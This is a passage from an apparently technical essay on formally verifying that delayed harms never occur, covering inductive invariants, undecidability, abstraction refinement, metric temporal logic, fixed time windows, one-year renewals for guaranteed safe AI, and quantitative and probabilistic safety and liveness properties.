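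Trying to prove an invariant exposes the problem much faster. The natural candidate is "the counter is at most 2,147,483,647". It is true at power-up, when the counter is at 0. But if the counter is at 2,147,483,647, the next tick makes it overflow, so condition 2 fails. An engineer or a solver can see this by looking at a single tick. A failed step doesn't always mean there is a defect, since the model may never reach the state in question, as with U₁₄ in the repaired release model. Here the counter goes up at every tick, so it will reach 2,147,483,647 if the power stays on long enough.

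The FAA required airlines to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. If every power-off resets the counter to 0, the invariant becomes "the counter is at most 1,036,800,000", the number of hundredths of a second in 120 days. Each tick raises the counter by one until it reaches this limit, when the power-off must take place. The limit is less than half of what the counter can hold, so even if an airline missed one power-off, the next one, on day 240, would still come in time.

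This proof relies on the airline's maintenance staff, just as the proof for the repaired release model relies on whoever carries out the remedy. The FAA called the power-offs an interim measure. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software for all six generator control units on each aircraft, and installing it ended the duty to switch off the power.

### Models with no general procedure

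Biere and colleagues consider only finite models. If a world model can contain arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, no procedure can decide "never harm" in every case. For any program, one can build a model in which harm occurs exactly when the program halts. A procedure that could decide "never harm" for all such models could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

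As long as each state has only finitely many successors, a verifier can search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and will eventually find harm if it is possible. If harm is impossible, the search never ends, and the verifier cannot tell at any stage whether harm is one step further on. A person who monitors "never harm" without a model is in much the same position.

Turing's result rules out a method that works for every model, but particular models can still have easy proofs. For example, a counter that starts at 0, has no upper limit and only goes up has infinitely many states, and the inductive invariant "the counter is at least 0" covers all of them.

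In practice, even a finite model often has too many states to check. Biere and colleagues give the example of an n-bit counter, which needs a number of components proportional to n but has 2ⁿ states. They report that the first model checkers, which listed states one by one, could handle a few million. Later ones represented whole sets of states by formulas and could handle 10²⁰ or more, but a 67-bit counter already has more than 10²⁰ states.

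### Simplified models and spurious violations

Verifiers deal with large models by simplifying them. If the simplified model over-approximates the detailed one, meaning that it includes every execution of the detailed model and possibly others, a proof of "never harm" in the simplified model also holds for the detailed one. A violation found in the simplified model may be spurious, because the simplification may have added the execution that contains it.

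For example, suppose we merge the states U₀ to U₁₄ of the repaired model into a single state, *Pending*, which has every transition that any of the fifteen had. *Pending* can then lead to itself, to *Clear* or to *Harm*. A search finds the path from *Pending* to *Harm*, although harm can't occur in the repaired model.

Biere and colleagues describe a fix in which a solver checks whether the violation also exists in the detailed model and, if it doesn't, uses the reason to refine the simplification. Here the reason is that harm requires more than four years without a remedy, so the refinement splits *Pending* into *Early*, for U₀ to U₄, and *Late*, for U₅ to U₁₄. *Early* leads to itself or to *Clear*, and *Late* leads to itself or to *Harm*. No step goes from *Early* to *Late*, since U₄ leads only to *Clear*. Harm is now unreachable, so the verifier has proved "never harm" for the repaired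 model with four states and no year count.

The same simplification is too coarse to prove "every release is eventually remedied". The simplified model can stay in *Early* forever, so it contains an execution in which the remedy never comes. This violation is spurious, because in the repaired model a remedy comes by year 5. To prove the requirement, the verifier would have to restore the year count.

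A verifier can also make a model too small, and then a proof may be worthless. An engineer who represented the 787's counter as a whole number with no upper limit could prove that it never overflows. The proof would be correct, but the aircraft would still lose power after 248 days. The proof for the repaired model would also give no protection if the true remedy period were only three years. The specification can also be wrong. Biere and colleagues write that nobody can know whether a specification is correct or complete, because nobody can be sure that it fully captures what they meant. In their view there is "no such thing as a 'correct system'", only a system that satisfies its specification.

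### Verifiable world models in 2025 and 2026

People wrote all the models in this section by hand. AI researchers would like systems to learn their world models from data, but they still want to be able to verify those models. Recent work is some way from a proof about harm that occurs years later.

Delgrange (2026) proposes that a language model write world models as programs in the input language of an existing model checker. The model checker would check each program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the system would then test the revised program against its environment. The programs would be explicit models that anyone could inspect, so searches and invariants like the ones above would apply to them. But the paper is a research agenda, with no proof that a learned model meets a requirement and no horizon over which anyone has verified one.

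Delgrange also acknowledges that existing methods have limits. Algorithms that compute a correct controller from a specification need an explicit, finite model and an exhaustive search of its states, which makes them impractical in open-ended settings. Methods that verify a system while it learns need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need to know the full dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

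Researchers have proved a guarantee called *safe policy improvement*. The system keeps a set of world models consistent with its data, and changes its policy only if the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every model in the set. This doesn't prove "never harm", because the new policy is only compared with the old one. If the old policy led to a release without a remedy, the new one may do so too. The guarantee also depends on which models are in the set. Ten years of data from the release example would be consistent with a model in which harm comes in year 15 and with one in which it never comes, and the set would have to include the first model to protect anyone from that harm.

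Delgrange suggests that a system should keep estimating how much its model differs from reality and use the estimate to limit how far ahead it plans. In his example, a delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor of a warehouse discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. By the same standard, if a model has learned from ten years of data, the verifier should mark year 15 as uncertified. Small errors can also build up with every step of a prediction, which is a separate reason for doubt.

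Robotics researchers already use the term "long-horizon", but for much shorter periods. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to April 2026 on robots that handle objects in tasks with many stages, where the horizon is a single task. The harms are delayed in a similar way to the release example, because a robot can misunderstand an instruction early on and do damage only when it touches something several stages later. Kim and colleagues separate formal guarantees from statistical and purely empirical evidence, and conclude that formal support is weak for long tasks involving physical contact.

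## What a fixed time window keeps and what it loses

A bounded check proves that something never happens only if the check goes deep enough, and an invariant that proves it at any depth can be hard to find. Developers and regulators can avoid both problems by requiring less, such as no harm within ten years instead of no harm ever. A time window like this makes some requirements easier to check, but it can also make a requirement stricter or exclude the harm people are worried about.

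### Metric temporal logic

When time advances in yearly steps, a formula such as F[1,5] remedy is shorthand for a longer one. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans presented in 1990, defines such formulas for events that can happen at any moment. An execution is then a timed word, a sequence of events with time stamps, such as (release, 0), (remedy, 3.4). F[1,5] remedy is true at the release if a remedy follows between one and five years later, regardless of how many other events occur in between.

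Yearly records can misstate the time between two events by almost a year. Alur, Feder and Henzinger, in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, point out that two events five clock ticks apart may really be 4.1 or 5.9 time units apart. If the release happens on 1 January of year 0 and the remedy on 31 December of year 5, a yearly record shows a gap of five years instead of almost six. If a remedy can no longer work once five years have passed since the release, a cautious yearly model should therefore require the remedy by year 4.

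Exact time is harder to reason about. No algorithm can decide for every MTL formula whether some execution satisfies it. Alur and colleagues show that formulas such as "every p is followed by a q exactly 5 time units later" are enough to cause this. Their Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL) prohibits exact times but allows any tolerance, however small, such as "between 4.9 and 5.1 time units". An algorithm can decide every MITL formula, though it may need exponential memory. Polynomial memory is enough if every time interval either has no end or starts at zero, as in G[0,10] ¬harm.

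In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell keep exact times and restrict the operators instead. In their fragment, Safety MTL, every "until" and "eventually" must have a finite time limit when the formula is written so that "not" applies only to single propositions. "Always" needs no time limit. Algorithms can decide whether any execution satisfies a formula, whether a given system satisfies it, and whether one formula implies another. These results apply to records of instantaneous events, such as releases and remedies. If the formulas describe the state of a system at every instant, Safety MTL is undecidable, like MTL.

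| Formula | Allowed in MITL | Allowed in Safety MTL |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬harm | yes | yes |
| G(release → F[1,5] remedy) | yes | yes |
| G(release → F remedy) | yes | no |
| G(release → (F[1,5] remedy ∨ F[15,15] harm)) | no | yes |

The last formula, a rule from the release example, uses F[15,15] to specify an exact time. A modeller could express the rule in MITL by writing F[14,16] harm, which is also more realistic because nobody could predict such a harm to the second.

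### Deadlines and the progress of time

In *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, Heim and Dimitrova show what can go wrong without a deadline. Their example specification requires an office building's front door to be locked at night, unlocked otherwise, and eventually opened if there is a fire. A controller can meet this specification by keeping the door locked during a fire at night and opening it in the morning.

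A deadline rules this out and also changes the class of the requirement. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, notes that "something good will happen eventually" is a classical liveness property, while "something good will happen within a certain time" has many characteristics of a safety property. This is because time advances by itself, so the deadline is sure to pass.

In yearly notation time has to advance, because every letter adds a year. With time stamps, this is a separate assumption. Henzinger (1991), in *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, examines how the class of a deadline depends on it. For "every release is remedied within 5 years", his results come out as follows:

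| Assumption about time stamps | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They can go backwards | liveness | After (release, 0), (inspection, 6), the event (remedy, 5) can still follow |
| They never go backwards but can stand still | neither | (release, 0), (inspection, 6) is a bad prefix, but a release followed by endless inspections at time 0 violates the requirement without having one |
| They never go backwards and eventually pass every number | safety | Every violation has a finite record that extends past the deadline |

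The requirement is thus a safety property *relative to* the progress of time. This applies the idea of a bad prefix relative to a model, where the model's only rule is that time advances without limit.

Time stamps can keep increasing and still never reach the deadline. Suppose inspections take place 4, 4½, 4¾, 4⅞, … years after the release, each halving the time left until year 5. Infinitely many events then fit into a single year. If there is never a remedy, the execution violates the requirement, but every finite record of it ends before year 5, when a remedy could still come. Ouaknine and Worrell exclude such executions, called Zeno executions, by definition. The ten-year window has a similar problem. If time never passes year 5, no record can confirm G[0,10] ¬harm.

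Excluding Zeno executions creates a different risk. If a modeller writes the inspection schedule into the world model as a rule that applies to every unremedied release, then time never reaches year 5 in any execution where a release goes unremedied. A verifier who excludes Zeno executions will exclude all of these and report a proof that harm never occurs. The proof is formally correct but worthless, because the model contains no realistic execution in which the remedy fails to come.

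Henzinger requires that every finite record of a system can continue into an execution in which time advances without limit, so a system can't meet a deadline by stopping the clock. *Liveness in Timed and Untimed Systems* (Gawlick, Segala and colleagues, 1993) likewise gives neither the system nor its environment control over the passage of time.

Engineers can write a deadline as an "eventually" with a time limit, which Henzinger considers often more intuitive. Because the time limit makes this a safety property, they can then verify it with the methods for safety properties, which are often simpler.

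### Requirements that observation always settles

With yearly steps, the record through year T shows whether harm occurred within T years. "No harm within T years" is therefore both a safety property and a co-safety property, unlike "never harm", which is only a safety property. With three propositions, one of which is harm, there are 8¹¹, or about 8.6 billion, possible records for years 0 to 10. About 4.2 million of them contain no harm and are good prefixes of G[0,10] ¬harm. The rest are bad prefixes.

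If there are only finitely many letters, a window is the only way to get this advantage.

**Claim.** If Σ is finite and P is both a safety and a co-safety property, there is a year T such that every record through year T is a good or bad prefix of P.

*Proof.* Call a record *open* if it is neither, and suppose that there are open records of every length. Every beginning of an open record is open too, and a record can continue in only finitely many ways in the next year. By Kőnig's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees, some infinite execution then has only open beginnings. But this execution either satisfies P, and has a good prefix, or violates P, and has a bad prefix. This is a contradiction. ∎

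If observation is always to settle whether a requirement is met, the requirement must therefore have a fixed last year. The claim fails if Σ is infinite. Suppose the letter for year 0 can contain any number n, and the requirement is that no harm occurs in year n. Observers can always settle this, but no single year T is late enough for every n.

Heim and Dimitrova note that writing out a bounded operator as nested "next" operators makes the formula exponentially longer than writing the bound as a binary number. For a window of 10,000 years, the number has 14 binary digits, while the formula needs 10,000 nested operators. To construct controllers, they replace the nested operators with countdown timers, so a bound of 50 steps takes one formula with a timer instead of 51 separate formulas. In their experiments, this method outperformed existing tools on specifications with large bounds.

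The method works because time advances in steps. In continuous time, no algorithm can construct a controller for every MTL specification, and Heim and Dimitrova report that this remains true for MITL and for the safety fragment of MTL. One exception is when engineers fix in advance the controller's clocks and the conditions it can test.

### Opposite effects on "always" and "eventually"

A window makes "always" easier to satisfy and "eventually" harder:

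G p ⇒ G[0,T] p

F[0,T] p ⇒ F p

If a specification contains both operators, a window changes it in both directions at once. Take the requirement that the plant eventually closes and harm never occurs, F closed ∧ G ¬harm, and restrict both operators to ten years:

| Execution | F closed ∧ G ¬harm | F[0,10] closed ∧ G[0,10] ¬harm |
|---|---|---|
| The plant closes in year 12, and there is no harm | true | false |
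| The plant closes in year 8, and harm occurs in year 15 | false | true |

Neither version implies the other, so proving or refuting the ten-year version doesn't prove or refute the original.

The effects are reversed when an operator is in the "if" part of a condition. Suppose the developer has paid a deposit and gets it back if no harm ever occurs:

G ¬harm → F refund.

In the execution with no remedy, harm occurs in year 15, so the formula doesn't require a refund. Nobody can be sure that harm will never occur, though, so the parties might agree on ten years instead:

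G[0,10] ¬harm → F refund.

Now the developer must get a refund, even though harm has been unavoidable since year 5. The window has weakened the condition for the refund, which makes the whole requirement stronger. Whoever has to pay for the harm in year 15 can no longer use the deposit.

When temporal operators are nested, either one can have a time window. In G(release → F remedy), limiting F to five years makes the requirement stricter for every release, while limiting G to ten years exempts all releases after year 10. With both limits, the formula is G[0,10](release → F[1,5] remedy). A release in year 10 then needs a remedy by year 15, so observers may have to wait until year 15 to confirm that the requirement was met, even though it covers only releases in the first ten years.

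"Never harm" is equivalent to all the windows together:

G ¬harm = G[0,0] ¬harm ∧ G[0,1] ¬harm ∧ G[0,2] ¬harm ∧ …

No fixed window is enough on its own to establish "never harm". For every T, an execution whose first harm comes in year T + 1 passes a check of the first T years but violates the property. Only a world model can rule out a first harm after year T, as it does if T is a completeness threshold.

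### Harm outside the window

Every execution of the release model satisfies G[0,10] ¬harm, because harm can occur only in year 15. A verifier could therefore prove that any policy meets this requirement, including one that makes the release and prevents every remedy. If there is no remedy, the record through year 5 is, relative to this model, a good prefix of "no harm within ten years" and a bad prefix of "never harm".

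A window of fifteen years would be long enough, but to choose it, people have to know the latency. Suppose instead that the latency of an unremedied release is random and has an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. The probability that the harm comes within T years is then

1 − e^(−T/20).

| Window | Share of harms that occur within it |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% |
| 20 years | 63% |
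| 60 years | 95% |
| 92 years | 99% |

A ten-year window misses most of the harms, and even a window as long as the mean latency misses more than a third. No finite window contains all of them. A harm that has not yet occurred still has a 39% chance of occurring in the next ten years, however long people have already waited.

A window without harm is therefore weak evidence that a release will never cause harm. Suppose half of all unremedied releases lead to harm with this latency and the other half never do. After ten years without harm, the probability that a given release is in the harmful half has fallen only from 50% to 38%. After 60 years, it is about 5%.

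The cut-off is also abrupt. Harm in year 10 violates the requirement, but equally severe harm in year 11 doesn't count. Discounting would instead reduce the weight of later harm gradually.

### When the window starts

So far, the only release has been in year 0, when the window starts. Now suppose that releases can happen in any year, each with the same five-year remedy period and fifteen-year latency. A release in year 8 with no remedy leads to harm in year 23.

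| Requirement | Last year covered for the release in year 8 | Covers the harm in year 23 | Observers can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G[0,15] ¬harm | 15 | no | yes, in year 15 |
| G(release → G[0,10] ¬harm) | 18 | no | no |
| G(release → G[0,15] ¬harm) | 23 | yes | no |

A window fixed at the start gives later releases less scrutiny. A release in year 14 gets only one year, so developers have a reason to delay risky acts until the window has almost closed. A window that opens with each release gives every release the same amount of time. If that window lasts fifteen years, it covers every harm that can occur in this model, so within the model the third requirement is equivalent to "never harm".

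However, observers can never confirm the requirement as a whole, because another release could always open a new window. They can still confirm that a particular release has passed its own window, which may be enough for a regulator who licenses each release separately.

### One-year renewals

A regulator can also let an AI system operate for a short, fixed period and require a new check before the next one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this as an option for guaranteed safe AI. When the period ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless a verifier has approved it for redeployment. They argue that a shorter time horizon makes verification more tractable.

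Consider the original release model with periods of one year. Before each year, the verifier checks whether harm could occur *in that year*, given the present state of the model. The execution with no remedy then goes as follows:

| Time of the check | Year it covers | Result | What could still prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| before year 0 | 0 | pass | blocking the release |
| end of years 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | pass | a remedy, but not a shutdown alone |
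| end of years 5 to 13 | 6 to 14 | pass | nothing |
| end of year 14 | 15 | fail | nothing |

The system passes fifteen checks and fails the sixteenth. The operator shuts it down at the end of year 14, and the harm still occurs a year later. Together the checks cover every year, but each covers only the year ahead, and the release has effects up to fifteen years later.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a shutdown isn't always safe. They give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody should disable while the car is moving, so they want a backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. In the release example, no backup system can bring about a safe state from the end of year 5 on.

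One can repair the scheme by separating how long the system may act from how far ahead the verifier examines its effects. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI already requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects. To apply this to a one-year deployment, the verifier has to show that nothing the system does in that year will ever lead to harm. The check before year 0 then fails unless the release is blocked or a remedy is certain.

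The verifier can also keep a one-year window if it adds a condition on the state at the end of the year, for example that harm must still be avoidable. The check at the end of year 4 now fails unless a remedy is certain in year 5, and people still have a year to arrange one. A developer who depends on a neighbour for the remedy needs a stricter condition, that the developer must still control the outcome at the end of every year.

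If the permitted states form an inductive invariant, each annual check establishes one more step of the proof that harm never occurs, and the verifier no longer has to search fifteen years ahead every time. Short periods therefore save computation, but someone still needs a model of the full fifteen years to work out which states to permit.

The main advantage of short periods is that people can correct the world model between them. Suppose researchers discover in year 2 that a remedy works only until year 3, not year 5. A verifier that uses the corrected model at the end of year 2 will require a remedy in the following year. A verifier that gave its approval only once, before year 0, would have relied on the old deadline. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if there are signs that the model is inaccurate.

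They give a simple calculation of how errors in the model accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees that the requirement holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per year and ε = 1%, the guarantee is 90% for ten years, 37% for a hundred years, 0.004% for a thousand years and zero for "never". Extending a proof to infinity therefore adds little assurance if nobody ever checks the model again. Harm may still never occur, since an error in the model need not lead to harm.

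Renewals also limit the number of releases. Suppose one release occurs each year from year 0, nobody remedies any of them, and the annual check looks only one year ahead. The check fails at the end of year 14, after fifteen releases. The five releases from years 10 to 14 can still be remedied, while the ten from years 0 to 9 will cause harm in years 15 to 24. The renewals come too late for those ten, but they prevent any further releases.

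### Time limits without a number

People often want a remedy within a fixed time but don't know what the limit should be. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, designers tend to write "eventually" as shorthand for "within k steps", with k unknown or too large to be convenient. Their logic, prompt-LTL, has a separate operator for this, Fₚ ("promptly"). A system satisfies a formula with Fₚ if there is a single number k such that replacing every Fₚ with F[0,k] makes the formula true in all the system's executions.

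A small system that they describe, adapted here to harm, shows the difference from an ordinary "eventually". A plant can run without harm for any number of years, or forever. If it ever causes harm, it does so for exactly one year and never again. Every execution satisfies F G ¬harm, "harm eventually ceases for good". But no single k is large enough for all executions, because the plant can run for more than k years before causing harm, so the system violates Fₚ G ¬harm.

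For a single remedy, the two operators agree in a finite model. A model with n states must visit some state twice during any delay of more than n years after a release. It could then repeat the steps between the two visits forever, and the remedy would never come. A finite model that satisfies "every release is eventually remedied" therefore also satisfies the version with Fₚ. This can fail in an infinite model, as Lamport's countdown from an arbitrarily large number shows.

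A prompt requirement is a hyperproperty, which concerns a set of executions taken together, rather than a property in the sense of a set of executions. Each execution of the plant has its own limit, but no single limit holds for all of them. Someone who monitors a single execution can't refute the requirement that some limit exists, because a larger k could always account for the delay so far.

A verifier can check a prompt requirement without searching for the bound k. Kupferman and colleagues divide each execution into alternating green and red blocks and require everything marked "promptly" to happen within two blocks. If no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k. Checking a finite system against such a requirement is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary temporal formulas.

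They also show that "if a eventually happens, b eventually happens" can hide different intentions. If a is the neighbouring country's consent and b is the remedy, the sentence could mean only that a remedy eventually comes if consent does. It could also mean that if consent ever comes, the remedy comes within a fixed time from the start, or that if consent comes within some limit, the remedy comes within a second limit that depends on the first. The last reading seems closest to what a developer waiting for a neighbour's consent could promise.

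A prompt requirement rules out unlimited waiting for a remedy to delayed harm. Like an ordinary "eventually", though, it may still permit a remedy that comes too late, for instance when the limit k is eight years and the remedy is needed within five. Showing that a limit exists is a useful first result while people are still investigating the remedy period, but they must later show that the limit is at most five years.

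### Records that stop before the execution does

A project may end, or a test may run out of time, before anyone can evaluate the whole formula. In *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (2003), Eisner and colleagues define three ways to read a formula on such a record:

- The *weak* reading treats everything still unresolved at the end of the record as satisfied.
- The *neutral* reading treats the record as if it were the whole execution, so "eventually" must have been fulfilled and "always" must have held so far.
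- The *strong* reading requires the record itself to establish the formula, so an "always" with no time limit can't count as satisfied just because it has held so far.

For the execution with no remedy, the record through year 10 gives these results:

| Requirement | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm, G ¬harm | true | true | false |
| A remedy eventually comes, F remedy | true | false | false |
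| No harm within 10 years, G[0,10] ¬harm | true | true | true |
| A remedy within 5 years, F[1,5] remedy | false | false | false |

The neutral reading in effect limits every operator to ten years, so it is lenient about "always" and strict about "eventually". The weak reading is lenient about both, and the strong reading is strict about both. A formula true in the strong reading is also true in the neutral one, and a formula true in the neutral reading is also true in the weak one.

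An auditor looking for definite violations can use the weak reading, but a regulator who wants proof of compliance needs the strong one. Without a world model, no one can tell from any of the readings of "never harm" that the harm is already unavoidable. The requirement of a remedy within five years fails under all three readings because its deadline has passed.

### The compliance period for Yucca Mountain

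Regulators of nuclear waste have had to choose a time window for harms that may come thousands of years later. For the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation dose that people nearby could receive during the first 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected this period. Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and the Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years, because the highest doses might come much later. The EPA then extended the period to one million years, with a less strict limit after the first 10,000. The new window is still fixed, but its length is based on the Academy's judgment that the site's geology would remain stable enough for predictions over about that time.

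## Harm stated as an amount or a probability

In the release example, *harm* is either true or false, but the rule for Yucca Mountain limits a radiation dose, which is an amount. Many delayed harms are also amounts, such as exposure to a pollutant or the number of deaths in a year. Others are risks that a specification can limit but rarely rule out. In both cases, it matters a great deal how the requirement combines the amounts or risks from different years.

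### Totals and averages

Suppose each letter of an execution also records an amount, such as the dose xₜ that a person receives in year t. A cap on the cumulative dose,

x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ C,

is a safety property. If the total exceeds C, the sum through some particular year already exceeds C, and no later dose can bring it down again.

The requirement that the total dose be at most C is a safety property, but if doses can be arbitrarily small, the requirement that it be less than C is not. For example, yearly doses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to exactly 1, which violates the requirement that the total be less than 1. But the sum through any given year is still below 1, and the person might receive nothing more, so this violation has no bad prefix. The difference disappears if instruments have a smallest reading.

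A cap on the long-run average is much weaker, because it permits a single catastrophe of any size. Suppose the execution with no remedy has 1,000 deaths in year 15 and none in any other year. The average is 62.5 deaths a year over the first 16 years, 10 over the first 100 and 0.1 over the first 10,000, and the long-run average is 0. After any finite number of deaths, the long-run average is still 0 if no more follow, so a cap on it has no bad prefixes and is a liveness property.

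One can repair this by applying the cap every year to the average so far. That is a safety property, and with a cap of 10 deaths a year, the 1,000 deaths violate it in year 15. But it allows more harm the longer the harm is delayed, because each harmless year beforehand lowers the average. If 160 people die in year 3, the average so far is 40, but if they die in year 15, it is exactly 10 and the execution passes. A rolling cap, such as at most 100 deaths in any ten consecutive years, is also a safety property, and under it harmless years can offset later deaths only within the same ten years.

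### Quantitative safety and liveness

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) generalises safety and liveness from yes-or-no requirements to values. A quantitative property is a function Φ that gives each infinite execution a value, such as a number from 0 to ∞. An ordinary property is the special case where the only values are 0 and 1.

They explain the definitions with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that keeps track of every value the execution could still have, and tests claims of the form "the value is at least v". Φ is a quantitative safety property if a finite record refutes every false claim of this form:

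∀σ, v: Φ(σ) < v ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: sup_β Φ(σᵢβ) < v.

Here sup_β is the least upper bound over all infinite continuations β. (This is the version for numbers. The original also covers values that can't all be ranked against each other.) Φ is a quantitative liveness property if every execution with less than the highest possible value has some false claim that no finite record refutes:

∀σ: Φ(σ) < ⊤ ⇒ ∃v > Φ(σ): ∀i ≥ 0: sup_β Φ(σᵢβ) ≥ v,

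where ⊤ is the highest possible value.

These definitions treat high values as good, but for harm low values are good, so the claims to test have the form "at most v". Henzinger and his co-authors cover this case by reversing the order of the values, and the rest of this discussion does the same.

The main examples concern a system that receives requests and grants them after some number of clock ticks. The *maximal* response time is a quantitative safety property in the reversed order, because a request that has waited more than v ticks refutes the claim that the maximum is at most v. The *average* response time is a liveness property in both orders. After any finite record, a request that is never granted would drive the average to infinity, and an endless series of requests granted immediately would drive it to zero, so no finite record can refute any claim about the average.

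The same contrast applies to the time between a release and its remedy, if releases can happen in any year. A maximum of five years is the familiar deadline. An average of five years lets people remedy half of the releases after one year and half after nine, and every release left for nine years leads to harm.

For the 1,000 deaths in year 15, some common measures of harm compare as follows:

| Measure | Value | Can a finite record refute "at most v"? |
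|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 1,000 | yes |
| Most deaths in any one year | 1,000 | yes |
| Highest average so far | 62.5 | yes |
| Long-run average | 0 | no |

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, an extended version written with Udi Boker, gives two results that explain the table. First, a measure of harm is a quantitative safety property exactly if each finite record can be assigned a number so that the value of an execution is the least upper bound of the numbers assigned to its finite records. For total deaths, that number is the deaths so far. Second, a measure is a liveness property in both orders if adding a finite beginning to an execution never changes its value. This is true of the long-run average, which is unaffected by anything that happens in the first 10,000 years.

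The definitions also agree with the ordinary ones. A numerical measure of harm is a quantitative safety property if and only if, for every value v, the requirement that harm be at most v is an ordinary safety property.

The theorem that splits every property into a safety and a liveness part carries over as well. In the original order, every quantitative property is the minimum of a quantitative safety property and a quantitative liveness property. With harm, the minimum becomes a maximum. An example adapted from theirs combines a cap with an average. Let Φ be the long-run average of yearly deaths if no year has more than 100, and let Φ be 100, the worst score, if any year does. The two parts are:

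- S is 0 if no year has more than 100 deaths, and 100 otherwise.
- L is the long-run average if no year has more than 100 deaths, and 0 otherwise.

Φ is the larger of S and L. In the execution with no remedy, S is 100 and L is 0, so Φ is 100. If 50 people die every second year, S is 0 and L is 25, so Φ is 25. A monitor can catch every breach of the cap in S but can never refute a claim about L, so an agency enforcing a combined standard like this has to rely on the cap.

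### Limits on the probability of harm

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities to temporal formulas. These two formulas limit the probability of harm to 1%, within 100 years and for all time:

P≤0.01[F[0,100] harm]

P≤0.01[F harm]

A state satisfies the second formula if the infinite executions that start there and include harm have a total probability of at most 1%. The formula therefore describes a probabilistic model rather than a single execution. If harm occurs in year 15, the limit may still have been met, because events with a probability of 1% sometimes happen.

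*Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) defines safety and liveness for such formulas by replacing executions with probabilistic trees. A tree contains all possible futures of a model, with a probability on each branch. The counterpart of a finite record is the tree cut off at a given year, which includes every branch up to then even though only one will happen. A verifier can construct this tree from a model, but not from a single observed history.

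A set of trees is then a safety property if every tree outside it has a finite part that no continuation can bring back into the set. It is a liveness property if every finite tree can grow into a member. Applied to harm, their examples come out as follows:

| Requirement | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of harm is at most 1% | P≤0.01[F harm] | safety |
| The probability of harm is less than 1% | P<0.01[F harm] | neither |
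| A remedy comes with probability at least 90% | P≥0.9[F remedy] | liveness |

"At most 1%" is a safety property because the probability of harm within n years grows towards the probability that harm ever occurs. If the latter is above 1%, the former exceeds 1% within some finite number of years. "Less than 1%" is not a safety property, for the same reason that the strict cap on a dose is not. In one of Katoen and colleagues' examples, at each step a process moves to state b with probability 40%, to state c with probability 40%, and otherwise tries again. The probability of having reached b is 40% after one step, 48% after two and 49.6% after three. It reaches 50% only in the limit, so no finite part of the tree violates "less than 50%".

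With the 100-year limit, the tree down to year 100 settles the matter either way, just as a time window does for ordinary formulas.

Katoen and colleagues also prove that every such requirement is a safety property combined with a liveness property. For "contained until remedied" with probability at least 90%, the safety part again replaces "until" with the weak until:

P≥0.9[(¬harm) W remedy].

They also show that a requirement is a safety property if and only if all its counterexamples are finite. A counterexample to a probability limit is usually a collection of histories, not a single one. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a history with harm in year 1 isn't enough to violate the 1% limit, because its probability is only 0.1%. The histories with first harm in years 1 to 10 have a total probability of 0.996%, and adding year 11 brings the total to 1.09%, which violates the limit. An engineer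 who wants to know why a design failed may therefore get a long list of unlikely accidents, none of which is the main cause.

The strictest limit on harm is a probability of zero. In the Markov chains that Katoen and colleagues study, where the next state depends only on the present one, harm meets this limit only if it is impossible, because any path to a harmful state takes finitely many steps, each with a positive probability. A remedy, however, can have probability 1 even though the model allows an execution in which no remedy occurs.

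### Small risks over a long time

If harm occurs with probability p in each year in which it has not occurred before, the probability that it occurs within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

However small p is, this approaches 1 as n grows. If the risks differ from year to year, the probability that harm ever occurs is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

This probability is never more than the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …. If every year's risk is below 100%, the probability is less than 1 exactly when that sum is finite. The table compares three risks that all begin at 0.1% in year 1.

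| Period | Constant at 0.1% | Shrinks by 1% a year | 0.1% divided by the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 0.95% | 0.29% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 6.1% | 0.52% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 9.5% | 0.75% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0.97% |
| forever | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

If the annual risk of harm starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% a year, the risks add up to 0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%, so the probability that harm ever occurs is at most 10%. The exact figure is 9.5%, almost the same as for a single century at a constant 0.1% a year.

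A limit below 100% on P[F harm] therefore requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total probability within the limit. Developers could achieve this by making a technology steadily safer or by ending the risky activity. A yearly limit does not require the risk to fall. For example, if a specification limits the probability of harm in the following year to 0.1% in every state, a constant yearly risk of 0.1% always meets it, even though harm is certain to occur eventually.

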